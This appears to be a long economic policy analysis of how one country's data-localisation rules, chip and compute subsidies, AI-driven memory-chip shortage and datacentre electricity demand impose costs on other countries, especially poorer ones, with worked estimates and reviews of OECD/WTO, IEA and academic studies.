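The GDPR does not require data to be stored in Europe, but 31% of the companies it affected had moved data processing to an EU affiliate or were considering it. Conditions on transferring data abroad can therefore have some of the same effects as a storage requirement.

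A small country can lose from a neighbour's rule even if it exports no digital services. In a hypothetical case, ten countries share a datacentre that costs 100 million dollars a year. Half of this is fixed, for the building, cables and core staff, and half varies with use. The biggest country, which accounts for 40% of the use, then requires its data to be stored at home. The datacentre's costs fall by only 20%, to 80 million dollars, so the other nine countries pay a third more per unit of use. Each of the nine may be too small to justify a datacentre of its own.

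A country that requires its data to be kept at home also bears a cost itself, because it pays for a new datacentre. Hinrich Foundation's *How do data localization policies impact global digital trade?* asserts that this burden is relatively heavier for countries with little digital infrastructure. That is plausible, but the size of the burden depends on how much of the cost is fixed and whether the provider absorbs some of it.

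In medical research, the harm may be less accurate diagnosis rather than higher prices. Suppose a Dutch team trains a program to detect eye disease from 100,000 scans, and the country that supplied 20,000 of them stops letting scans leave. The team then has fewer scans from patients like those in that country, so the program may make more mistakes with similar patients elsewhere, including in countries that never restricted data. The team may not notice, because it has also lost the scans it would have used to test for the problem.

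*Science* reported in 2019 that Finland's public health institute had stopped sharing data from a diabetes study with the US National Institutes of Health after the GDPR took effect. Researchers can sometimes work around such rules by training a model inside each hospital and sharing only the changes to the model, but each hospital then needs the computers and staff to do this.

The Policy Center for the New South makes the broader argument that AI models trained on separate national datasets could contradict one another and deepen mistrust between countries. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be hard to separate from the effects of censorship or of choices made by the companies that train the models.

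### What the estimates cover

The OECD and WTO ran the most detailed simulations, using a general equilibrium model, which links many markets and countries. In the model, data rules can make exporting more expensive, raise the cost of managing data, and increase sales by making customers trust foreign companies more.

| Hypothetical change | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every country demands case-by-case approval for data to leave | −8.45% | −4.53% |
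| Rival blocs demand it only of each other | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| Countries with no rules or very strict ones adopt safeguards like the EU's or looser ones | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Every country keeps finance, telecoms and IT data at home | −0.95% | −0.56% |
| Every country drops its localisation rules | +0.26% | +0.18% |
| Every country requires a local copy and nothing stricter | +0.19% | +0.04% |

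The last change produces a small gain because some countries would relax stricter rules, but the OECD's summary of the study gives a loss of under 0.1%. In the model, if every country dropped its conditions on data transfers, exporting would become cheaper, but world GDP would fall by 0.91% because customers would trust foreign suppliers less. A country can therefore gain from another country's privacy law.

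Most of these totals are a poor measure of harm to third countries because they combine the effects of each country's rules on itself with their effects on others. For example, low-income economies would gain more than 1% of GDP if every country dropped its localisation rules, mainly because their own rules are strict.

Two of the model's results are more informative about spillovers. When countries with no rules or very strict ones adopt safeguards, high-income economies gain about 0.5% of GDP, largely because of the changes in poorer countries. When the blocs restrict data flows to each other, lower-middle-income economies gain 0.2%, since many belong to neither bloc and trade shifts towards them, while low-income economies lose about 0.5%. But the model assumes that non-aligned countries face no new costs in dealing with either bloc, so it leaves out expenses like the Kenyan company's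 second set of servers.

OECD/WTO present the scenarios as illustrations, and some of the inputs are weak. Many of the cost figures come from a questionnaire answered by 85 companies, 25 of them Japanese, and around 30% of respondents did not know what localisation would cost them. The average estimate was that a storage rule combined with a ban on transfers would raise data management costs by about 55%. Roughly 40 of those 55 percentage points come from the 8% of companies that said they would have to stop operating in some markets, because the researchers assumed a 500% cost increase for them. If the researchers had assumed 100%, the average would have been about 23%.

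Ferracane and colleagues tested whether digital trade rose after actual EU decisions to grant adequacy. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance. In the version published in *Economica* (2026), digital trade with the EU rose by 7 to 9% relative to other trade. Countries with adequacy also traded more with one another, but only if the United States is counted among them.

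This is probably the best evidence on what the EU's conditions cost exporters outside it. For a country with 500 million dollars of digital trade with the EU, 8% would be 40 million dollars of trade. Being left out would reduce the country's income by much less, because the workers and capital could move to other uses.

Some of the 8% may also be trade diversion. Suppose two countries each sell $100 million of digital services to the EU, and only one receives adequacy. If that country takes $4 million in sales from the other, it will sell $104 million and the other $96 million, a gap of about 8%, with no change in total trade. Customers in the EU would be nearly unaffected, but the excluded country would lose 4% of its sales. The Commission also considers political relations when it chooses partners, so a country cannot be sure of receiving adequacy by copying the GDPR.

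Countries that copy these rules may reduce their own trade and their neighbours'. *The Brussels effect in Africa*, a gravity-model study of 54 countries, found that conditions on data transfers and ambitious privacy laws were associated with less trade in digital services within Africa, although the results differed by income level.

Ito and Tomiura (2025), in *The Productivity Effects of Cross-border Data Flows*, examined what a company might forgo by not collecting data abroad. They compared 300 Japanese companies that started doing so between 2019 and 2021 with 1,500 that did not, and found that productivity then grew faster at the companies that started. They adjusted for differences such as exporting and research spending, but companies may have started collecting foreign data because they were already expanding. They also did not test the effect of any rule.

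### Why estimates based on an index are fragile

Many trade studies turn each country's laws into a score and ask whether countries with higher scores trade less. OECD/WTO use the OECD's index of restrictions on digital services trade, in which a strict rule on data transfers adds 0.04 points. They convert this into an increase in export costs with

$$\text{cost increase} = \exp\left(\frac{\beta \times \Delta I}{\theta}\right) - 1$$

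where $\Delta I$ is the change in the index, $\beta$ measures how strongly trade responds to the index, and $\theta$ how strongly it responds to costs. For the category "other business services", which would include payroll, the result is 23%. But the 0.04 reflects a judgement about how much weight data rules deserve in the index. With half the weight and the same $\beta$ and $\theta$, the same law would raise costs by only 11%.

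Scoring also hides differences between laws. The index gives the same score to a country that lets companies write their own data contracts and to one that requires officially approved terms. Two researchers could also reasonably put India at opposite ends of a scale, because the content of its 2023 data protection act is in dispute. Policy Center for the New South writes that the act requires localisation, but the act lets personal data leave for any country that the government has not restricted.

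The estimate of $\beta$ also has problems. It relates a country's exports to that country's own restrictions, so it does not measure how those restrictions affect other countries. Countries with many digital restrictions also tend to differ in other ways, such as having more state-owned companies. The same regression implies that two countries with a trade agreement trade 64% less with each other than otherwise similar countries without one. This is hard to believe and suggests that the equation is missing something.

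Some studies reduce these problems by looking within countries. *Do Data Policy Restrictions Inhibit Trade in Services?* tests whether strict rules hold back imports of data-intensive services more than imports of other services. This comparison removes anything that affects all of a country's services equally. Sun and Trefler (2023, cited by OECD/WTO) found that adopting AI increased companies' foreign users tenfold, but that the effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows. That result is about exporters, but it still depends on the OECD's index.

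### Localisation as a defence

Many developing countries say that their data rules are themselves a response to harm from abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US technology companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A Ghanaian ministry that keeps its records with an American cloud company is therefore exposed to a law that Ghana had no vote on. China's National Intelligence Law gives its security authorities similar power over Chinese organisations. Developing countries also worry about depending on foreign technology, a concern that the June 2026 interruption to Anthropic's models made more concrete. They complain, too, that foreign companies profit from their data while little of the money stays in the country.

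If a country adopts a localisation rule in response to an earlier spillover, it makes sense to count the harms of both. An American cloud company that has to build a datacentre in Ghana is partly paying for the consequences of its own country's law, but the Kenyan payroll company is not.

Local storage alone offers little protection against the CLOUD Act, because an American company remains subject to American orders even when its servers are in Accra. A government worried about this has to restrict who owns or controls the provider, which excludes more foreign companies. The United States is resisting such restrictions, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has told diplomats to challenge foreign rules that could lead American technology companies to lose contracts, according to International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026). Local storage can also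 make it easier for a government to spy on its own citizens.

A government that only wants its inspectors to be able to see company records can use a less burdensome rule. New Zealand, for example, lets companies keep business records abroad as long as the tax authorities can get access to them. By Benvenisti's minimum standard, a government should not insist on local servers if it could achieve its aim this way without making its citizens worse off.

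### Does localisation build local industry?

The economic case for localisation is that local companies need protection until they are large enough to compete. Goldfarb and Trefler, quoted by the Japanese research institute RIETI, argued that localisation "could favour domestic firms". This argument depends on the gains companies make from growing larger and attracting more users. The OECD/WTO model leaves those gains out, so it can't test the argument properly. In the OECD/WTO questionnaire, only 19% of companies thought localisation helped domestic innovation, but most respondents were large companies, which have reason to dislike such rules.

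In the Japanese survey, three times as many companies turned to their own affiliate in the country as to a local contractor. This suggests that the rules brought some business to the countries that made them, but that foreign companies kept most of it in-house. The affiliates may still hire local engineers and pay local taxes.

India's experience with payments supports this. In 2018 its central bank ordered payment companies to store their Indian data only in India. Seven years later, two American-owned apps, Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay, handled about four-fifths of transactions on India's main instant payment system. Indian companies do use the system's data for credit scoring and fraud detection, but they can because India built the system as a public network, which it launched two years before the storage rule.

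Data rules may have helped China's large cloud companies. But China also blocked many foreign websites and has more than a billion internet users, so its success does not show what localisation would do alone. A country of two million people would find it much harder to build such companies, because they would have few customers at home and would need other countries to let their data out.

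## Who else pays when governments subsidise chips and computing power?

A government that wants its own chip or AI industry can subsidise one instead of protecting it with data rules. The United States gives companies a tax credit worth 35% of what they invest in a chip factory, if construction begins by the end of 2026. A new factory costs about 20 billion dollars (Bown and Wang, 2024), so the credit can be worth up to 7 billion dollars, roughly half of Rwanda's annual GDP.

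These are the main programmes running in 2026, with the amounts that governments announced:

| | Chip factories | State stakes in chip companies | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion in grants, plus the 35% tax credit | About 10% of Intel, bought for $8.9 billion in 2025 | Pilot scheme for researchers; immediate tax write-off for servers |
| EU | €43 billion by 2030, including private money | None at EU level | €20 billion fund for large AI datacentres |
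| Japan | Over ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) by 2030 for chips and AI | Part of Rapidus, a new chipmaker | Included in the ¥10 trillion |
| South Korea | 20% tax credit for large companies; ₩33 trillion ($23 billion) package, partly loans | None of note | More than 50,000 AI processors |
| China | ¥344 billion ($47 billion) in the third national chip fund | Many, held through the chip funds | City vouchers for start-ups |
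| India | ₹760 billion ($10 billion), covering up to half the cost of a plant | None of note | ₹104 billion ($1.2 billion) AI programme, including subsidised rental |

The amounts can't be added up, because they mix grants with loans and cover different periods. They are also promises that governments often take years to pay out.

### How a subsidy reaches other countries

Chip buyers abroad gain if a subsidy lowers prices. When a grant lets a factory sell a phone processor for 18 dollars instead of 20, phone makers everywhere save 2 dollars on each one, and the taxpayers who funded the grant bear the cost.

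Countries that make chips, or hope to, can lose factories and engineers. Suppose a company could build a plant for 18 billion dollars in Malaysia or 22 billion in the United States. The American tax credit cuts the company's US cost to 14.3 billion, so it builds in the United States. Malaysia loses the plant, and the world spends 4 billion dollars more on the same factory. Some of that extra cost may be worth paying, since a plant outside Asia protects buyers everywhere if an earthquake or a war stops production in Taiwan.

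Malaysia could win the plant back with a subsidy of just over $3.7 billion, about $110 per Malaysian. Its taxpayers would then pay for a factory they would have got for nothing if neither country had offered a subsidy. Malawi, with a GDP of around $11 billion, could not make such an offer.

Subsidised projects also compete with everyone else for scarce inputs. If ASML can make only so many lithography machines a year, an order from a subsidised factory in Arizona may delay delivery to an unsubsidised factory elsewhere. A government that buys AI processors also takes some of the world's supply of memory chips, which those processors need.

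### Aaronson's case against AI nationalism

Economists call a policy beggar-thy-neighbour if it benefits one country at the expense of others. Joan Robinson used the term in 1937 for the tariffs and currency devaluations with which countries tried to protect jobs during the Depression. Susan Aaronson (2025) argues in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that some AI policies now fit this definition. Her evidence is a qualitative account of what governments have done, based on official documents, news reports and earlier research, and she describes her cases as "selective, descriptive and incomplete".

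Three of Aaronson's cases are subsidies for compute. The EU's "AI factories", which are supercomputers for training AI models, are open only to European users. Some 17 Chinese city governments have promised start-ups vouchers for time in state-run datacentres. An American pilot scheme serves researchers in the United States. Aaronson concludes that such programmes may distort trade if they shut foreigners out, but that governments did not design them to do so. Her main example of a beggar-thy-neighbour policy is the US effort to deny China chips, data and capital. That policy is not a subsidy, and China is its target rather than a bystander.

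She argues that developing countries, as bystanders, need AI to keep their exports competitive and must buy it from companies in the countries that subsidise it. She adds that few governments can afford to compete, and that even Germany cannot keep up with the biggest spenders.

Aaronson gives no estimate of what these countries lose, and some of them may gain. Suppose a voucher halves a Shenzhen start-up's $1 million computing bill. A Vietnamese competitor may lose customers, while Vietnamese businesses that buy the start-up's software may pay less. That gain could disappear if, as Aaronson worries, subsidised companies later drive out their rivals and raise prices. She also accepts that competition in AI investment could produce more innovation.

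The Chinese vouchers are partly a response to US export controls on chips, which had raised the cost of computing in China. A Vietnamese company that loses sales to a subsidised Chinese one may therefore be bearing some of the cost of those controls.

### Learning that crosses borders

In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2026, first issued in 2024), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues are more hopeful about subsidies for making chips because of learning by doing. A factory's costs fall as its engineers find out what spoils chips and fix it. If what they learn also lowers costs at factories abroad, a subsidy in one country partly benefits its competitors.

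The study used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which companies that design chips but own no factories reported what they paid for finished wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers made for such companies and leaves out memory chips. It records the country where each order was manufactured but not the factory, so the study treats each country as a single producer.

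The survey contains prices, not costs. Goldberg and colleagues inferred the costs with a model in which producers accept lower profits early on in order to gain experience. In the model, the cost $c$ of making a wafer depends on experience $H$:

$$c \propto H^{\gamma}, \qquad H = 1 + Y_{\text{own}} + \alpha\,Y_{\text{other}} + \mu\,Y_{\text{abroad}}$$

Here $Y_{\text{own}}$ is the number of wafers that the producer has already made with the same technology, $Y_{\text{other}}$ is the number it has made with other technologies, and $Y_{\text{abroad}}$ is the number that producers in other countries have made with the same technology. The estimate of $\gamma$ is −0.36, so costs fall by about 22% each time experience doubles (95% confidence interval 16 to 28%). The estimate of $\mu$ is 0.14, so a wafer made abroad adds about a seventh as much experience as one made at home.

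These small contributions add up because the rest of the world makes so many wafers. Suppose a newcomer has made 20,000 wafers, all with one technology, while foreign producers have made a million. The foreign wafers add the equivalent of 140,000 to the newcomer's experience, bringing it to 160,000. If subsidies abroad lead to another million wafers, its experience rises to 300,000 and its costs fall by about 20%, although its own government has spent nothing.

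The evidence for this comes from latecomers' prices. Taiwan and Japan started with high prices for a new technology and cut them quickly, whereas China and other followers started lower and cut more slowly. In the model, followers could start lower because they had learned from the leaders. Excluding learning across borders and between technologies, the estimated learning rate is only 4.5%.

Subsidies could also explain low starting prices, if governments support their factories most heavily in the early years. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out for China, but they point out that every follower country shows the same pattern. The learning rate is also unsettled. *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a set of slides from October 2025 (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025), put it at 44%, with a confidence interval of 21 to 60%, but the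 team's estimate four months later was half as large.

A country that makes no chips has no factory that could learn from foreign ones, so it can gain only through lower prices. The gain per phone is probably small. The study finds that production costs in South Korea were 6.6% lower than in Taiwan for reasons outside the model, and interprets the difference as subsidy. A 6.6% saving on a 15-dollar processor in a 100-dollar phone would lower the phone's price by about 1 dollar, but only if the chip designer and the phone maker both passed it on. The saving could also vanish if experience makes one producer so dominant that it can raise its prices.

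Goldberg and colleagues have not yet simulated how a subsidy, or a subsidy race between governments, would affect other countries. They conclude from their estimates of learning that subsidies can help foreigners, but they have not put a dollar figure on that benefit.

They also warn that the learning depends on companies sharing what they know. They found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. If companies or governments stop sharing that technology, as export controls on China require, foreign factories lose sales to subsidised ones and learn little in return. Aaronson's pessimism about a more closed world is therefore compatible with the study's findings. In such a world, chip buyers in Kenya could still benefit from cheaper chips, but an Indian factory would struggle to catch up.

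### The memory-chip shortage

Memory chips, which the learning study leaves out, have become much more expensive since late 2025. The contract prices that memory makers agree with large buyers rose by 45 to 50% for standard DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. The market research firm TrendForce forecast a further rise of 90 to 95% for the next quarter (Evertiq, 2026). Memory prices rose by another 80 to 90% in the second quarter of 2026, according to ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability* (2026), which cites Counterpoint and the GSMA, the mobile operators' association.

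Prices have since risen more slowly. TrendForce forecast increases of 13 to 18% for the third quarter (TechNews, *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂*, 2026) and 10 to 15% for the fourth (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). Compounding the five quarterly increases would put standard DRAM at six to seven and a half times its price in the third quarter of 2025. This estimate is rough because three of the five figures are forecasts and the second-quarter figure may cover other kinds of memory.

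Sales figures support the general scale of buyers' losses. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose from 53.6 billion dollars in the fourth quarter of 2025 (I-Connect007) to 192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, received 128 billion of the 192.6 billion, so much of what buyers lost went to these two companies.

AI servers started the shortage. They use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked beside an AI processor to move data between them faster. Micron has said that HBM uses about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as standard DRAM. Makers accepted this because HBM sold for four to five times as much as ordinary server memory, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

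Cloud companies also began stocking up on ordinary server memory in the third quarter of 2025, when orders for AI servers exceeded expectations. Its price rose so fast that TrendForce expected HBM's price premium over it to shrink to between one and two times by the end of 2026. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that makers were still moving capacity from phone memory to server memory in October 2026, and the supply for PCs may shrink in 2027.

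Forecasts of total DRAM supply differ. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. 박 reports that TrendForce expects DRAM shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. About half of purchases are under long-term contracts that cap the price, so buyers without one are more exposed to price rises.

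### What the shortage did to phone buyers

Cheap phones are affected most because memory makes up so much of their cost. *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock* (Mzekandaba, 2026) cites the research firm Omdia, which found that memory made up more than 64% of component costs in phones priced under 99 dollars in the first quarter of 2026. If an 80-dollar phone contained 60 dollars' worth of components that quarter, including 38 dollars' worth of memory, an 85% rise in the price of memory would add 32 dollars to the cost of making it. The maker could raise the phone's price by 40%, put in less memory or stop selling it. The GSMA's head said in *AI driven chip shortage slowing efforts to get world online*, published by The Standard, that many makers have "reduced their efforts on low-end devices".

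At the end of 2025, before most of the price rise, a basic internet phone already cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76% of their average monthly income, ITWeb reports. A 40% price increase would raise that to 106%. Buyers in Mozambique, Malawi, Burundi and Liberia are among the most sensitive to price, according to Le360's *Africa's low-cost smartphone market comes under pressure as memory costs surge*. The GSMA had estimated that almost 1.6 billion more people could afford a smartphone if it cost $30, but it now says memory prices are putting such a phone out of reach.

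Smartphone shipments in Africa were 12% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Memory crisis weighs on Africa's smartphone market* (Davison, 2026). Shipments in Latin America fell by 12% in the second quarter, and those of cheaper phones fell most, according to *Memory costs push consumers towards pricier smartphones* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Omdia forecasts that worldwide shipments of phones under 400 dollars will fall by more than 22% in 2026.

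The evidence on computers is more limited. Gibson (2026) reports in *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices* that PC and laptop makers raised prices before phone makers did, but this does not show how many fewer computers people in poor countries bought.

### How much of the shortage is due to policy?

None of these figures separates the effect of policy from that of private demand, and the market researchers who produced them mostly attribute the price rises to AI. The timing supports this, since prices rose sharply just as server orders exceeded expectations. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and that memory will make up 47% of it. For every 100 dollars they spent in 2025, they would spend 198 in 2026, with 93 going on memory and 105 on everything else. Much of the increase may therefore reflect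 higher memory prices rather than more equipment.

A rough calculation can at least show which policies might matter. Memory supply is almost fixed in the short run because a new factory takes years to build. If buyers are also slow to cut back, so that a 10% price rise reduces the quantity they want by only 2%, an extra 1% of demand raises the price by about 5%. The results below all depend on this assumption about buyers.

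Public purchases of compute look too small to affect memory prices much. South Korea's 50,000 processors, each with 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, would use as much factory capacity as the memory in about 7 million basic phones, or 0.6% of the phones sold worldwide in a year. Even if phones used all the world's memory, the purchase would raise memory prices by only 3%.

Tax breaks may matter more. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of a server from their taxable profits in the year they buy it, which makes the server about 2 or 3% cheaper after tax. If cloud companies respond by buying 3% more servers, and servers use half of all memory, the price of memory rises by about 8%.

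Export controls could have had a larger effect, because they restrict the machines that China's CXMT, which has a tenth of the DRAM market, can buy. If CXMT had grown twice as large without the controls, world supply would be about a tenth higher and prices 38% lower, but a price that has risen sixfold would still have nearly quadrupled. Nobody knows how large CXMT would have been, and the controls also help lower prices for other buyers by keeping Chinese companies from buying foreign HBM, which leaves more for everyone else.

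Tariffs are a less likely cause of the price rise. A US tariff on chips raises prices at home but tends to lower them elsewhere by reducing American demand. Buyers who feared tariffs may have stockpiled memory in 2025, but a burst of stockpiling would not usually keep prices rising for a year. Memory makers' own stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

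Subsidies for memory factories should eventually lower prices, but they have come too late for this shortage. Micron has received about 6 billion dollars in US grants for new plants, and the first, in Idaho, is not due to produce chips until 2027. Supply may also have been limited because the dominant makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, were wary of building factories after heavy losses in 2023.

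Private demand therefore probably accounts for most of the price rise, and policy adds an amount that nobody has measured. The 12% fall in Africa's phone shipments reflects the effect of the whole shortage, not just the part caused by any government's subsidies or export controls.

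## How does datacentre electricity demand in one country raise costs in another?

Supplying electricity to the servers that pushed up memory prices can also raise costs abroad, because countries share power lines, fuel markets, equipment makers and a climate. When one country limits datacentres, companies may build them in a neighbouring country instead.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used estimates. Datacentres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption at AI-focused datacentres grew by 50%. One TWh would supply about 95,000 American homes for a year. Datacentres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity, which totalled 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to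 accelerate*.

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that datacentres would use roughly 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). In April it had projected 950 TWh. A United Nations University study estimated 935 TWh (*UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*, 2026).

The United States uses about half of the electricity that datacentres consume worldwide. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*, a German study that models consumption from a list of about 6,700 datacentres, puts 2025 consumption at 247 TWh in the United States and 86 TWh in Europe. The IEA estimated that in 2024 the United States used 45% of the world total, China 25% and Europe 15%.

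These figures are all estimates, because few governments make datacentres report their consumption. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) describes how a Harvard team estimated the consumption of the largest American ones. The team listed 403 "hyperscale" sites and checked each against satellite images. It couldn't see how hard the servers were working, so it modelled several possibilities. In *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, the team estimated that the sites used 68 to 99 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025, or 1.5 to 2.2% of US electricity. *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) gives the central estimate as about 82 TWh.

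The Harvard study's figure is a third of Öko-Institut's for the United States, but the two are compatible because the Harvard study leaves out thousands of smaller datacentres and covers an earlier period. Öko-Institut's 247 TWh would be about 5.4% of US electricity. This is close to the 6% that, according to IET, an industry think tank called the International Data Centre Authority claims for both the US and the UK.

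### Policies that add to demand

A US executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to speed up permits for datacentres that need more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new power, and to offer them federal land. The Energy Department then picked four of its own sites for datacentres. More than 30 states exempt datacentre equipment from sales tax, on top of the federal tax write-off for servers. The British government announced in November 2025 that datacentres in certain zones would get electricity discounts, of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. At the full discount, a 100 MW datacentre running constantly would save about £21 million a year.

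Other policies guarantee prices to power producers. In January 2026 the White House and several state governors urged PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington DC, to hold an auction in which technology companies would pay to guarantee new power plants 15 years of income.

It is much less clear how much these policies add to world demand than how many datacentres they attract. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the datacentre investment that benefited from the state's tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Most of that investment would presumably have gone to another state. Virginia now has 142 of the 403 sites in the Harvard study and accounts for about a quarter of their electricity use, but the national total might have been nearly the same without the exemption.

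Moving a datacentre can still affect foreigners. Generating a megawatt-hour emits over twice as much carbon dioxide in Wyoming as in Oregon, according to Dominici. A tax break that moves a datacentre from Oregon to Wyoming therefore raises emissions even though electricity use stays the same.

### Shared grids

In most wholesale electricity markets, the most expensive power plant needed in a given hour sets the price for everyone. Where two countries share a market, new demand in one can therefore raise the price in both.

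Ireland is probably the clearest case. The Republic and Northern Ireland, which is part of the United Kingdom, have had a single wholesale market since 2007. Datacentres took 22% of the Republic's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to its Central Statistics Office. Suppose in some hour the island has 5,000 MW of plants that can run for €50 per MWh or less, and the next plant costs €80. If datacentres in Dublin raise demand from 4,900 to 5,100 MW, the wholesale price rises to €80 in Belfast too. Northern Ireland uses about 7.5 TWh a year, so each €1 per MWh added to the average price costs its customers about €7.5 million a year, or €4 per person.

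The 22% measures electricity use rather than prices. To find what datacentres cost Northern Ireland, someone would have to simulate the market without them. PJM's independent market monitor has done this in the United States. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a later year, and the monitor re-ran the 2025–26 auction without existing and forecast datacentres. It estimated that they accounted for 9.3 billion dollars of the 14.7 billion dollar total. That is about 140 dollars for each of the 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

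In the model, customers in New Jersey thus paid more because of datacentres in Virginia. These are states, but the mechanism would work the same way between countries that share a market. If only a cable joins two markets, a price rise in one stops spreading to the other once the cable is full. Governments take this effect seriously even when datacentres are not the cause. In 2024 Sweden's government refused to build a new cable to Germany because it expected German demand to raise prices in southern Sweden.

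More demand can also lower prices. The IEA points out that a power system with spare capacity can spread the fixed costs of its plants and lines over more sales. The risk of higher prices is greatest where datacentres are built faster than new power plants.

### Gas

Natural gas supplied about 38% of the electricity for the 403 American sites, according to Dominici. The United States is also the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which tankers carry to Europe and Asia. Burning gas for datacentres could therefore leave less for export.

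In the short run it mostly doesn't. Gas is usually so much cheaper in the United States than overseas that exporters run their terminals close to full, and a moderate rise in the American price won't stop them. Many foreign buyers pay more anyway, because their contracts tie the price of LNG to the price of gas in Louisiana. A typical contract sets

$$P = 1.15 \times H + F$$

where $H$ is the price at Henry Hub, the Louisiana trading point, and $F$ is a fixed fee for liquefying the gas. If datacentres raise $H$ by 1 dollar per million British thermal units (the usual unit for gas), the buyer pays 1.15 dollars more. A tanker carries about 3.7 million of these units, so each cargo costs an extra 4.3 million dollars.

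The actual rise is probably much smaller than 1 dollar. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts (GW) of gas plants on datacentre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States. If they run at 60% of capacity and turn 40% of the gas's energy into electricity, they will burn roughly 19 to 34 billion cubic metres a year, or 2 to 3% of US production. If each 1% of extra demand raises the price by 2%, gas at 4 dollars would cost 14 to 24 cents more, adding 0.6 to 1 million dollars to a cargo worth about 26 million. Gas burned for datacentres in ordinary power plants would raise the price further.

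This estimate is inferred from assumed efficiencies and price responses, and is not a measurement of how datacentres affect gas bills. Buyers without such contracts pay the world price, which rises only if the United States exports less than it otherwise would. That could happen later if higher domestic prices discourage companies from building new export terminals.

Datacentres don't explain most of what gas importers paid in 2026. The war in the Middle East disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's LNG. Gas prices in Asia and Europe reached their highest levels since the 2022–23 energy crisis, according to the IEA. The agency described the crisis as the largest energy shock in history, according to the headline of Evans (2026), in *IEA*.

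### Turbines and transformers

A country that wants to build a gas plant competes with datacentres for turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large ones. Worldwide orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and some buyers pay years ahead to reserve a place in the queue.

Datacentres that generate their own power need spare turbines because their load varies and turbines sometimes break down. The IEA estimates that this adds 30 to 70% to the capacity they have to build, so a datacentre that needs 100 MW would buy 130 to 170 MW of generators.

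The head of NextEra, an American power company, said in 2025 that a gas plant that had cost 785 dollars per kilowatt to build in 2022 would now cost 2,400. NextEra also sells wind and solar power, so it had a reason to stress the increase, and the figure covers labour and other equipment too. But even a smaller rise would matter to a poor country. If the cost rose from 1,000 to 2,000 dollars per kilowatt, a 400 MW plant would cost an extra 400 million dollars. If the country borrowed that money at 10% over 20 years and ran the plant at 60% of capacity, the plant's electricity would cost 2.2 cents more per kilowatt-hour.

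Waiting for turbines can be worse. If the country burns diesel in the meantime, at an extra 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each year's delay costs it about 210 million dollars. IEEFA, a research institute critical of new gas plants, warned in 2025 that turbine shortages were adding to the problems of gas projects in Vietnam and the Philippines.

Datacentres are only one cause of the queue. Gulf states and utilities replacing coal plants have also ordered many turbines. The 15 to 27 GW expected at datacentres comes to 3 to 5 GW a year, while GE Vernova alone planned to make about 20 GW a year from 2026. However, the datacentre figure excludes turbines that utilities buy to serve datacentres through the grid. The IEA found that the share prices of turbine and electrical equipment makers have become more closely linked to AI, which suggests that investors expect datacentres to matter to these companies.

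The shortage of transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, is older. In *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), the IEA reported waits of up to four years for large transformers and prices about 75% higher than in 2019. Much of the increase in waits and prices came before AI was a large source of demand, as countries expanded grids and connected wind and solar farms. Orders, waits and prices are measured, but any estimate of how much American datacentres add to a Vietnamese utility's delay is an inference.

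### Emissions

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so datacentre emissions can raise costs in another country even without a shared market. According to Dominici, the 403 American sites were responsible for about 25.7 million tonnes in a year (range 21 to 31 million). Dividing that by 82 TWh gives 0.313 tonnes per MWh.

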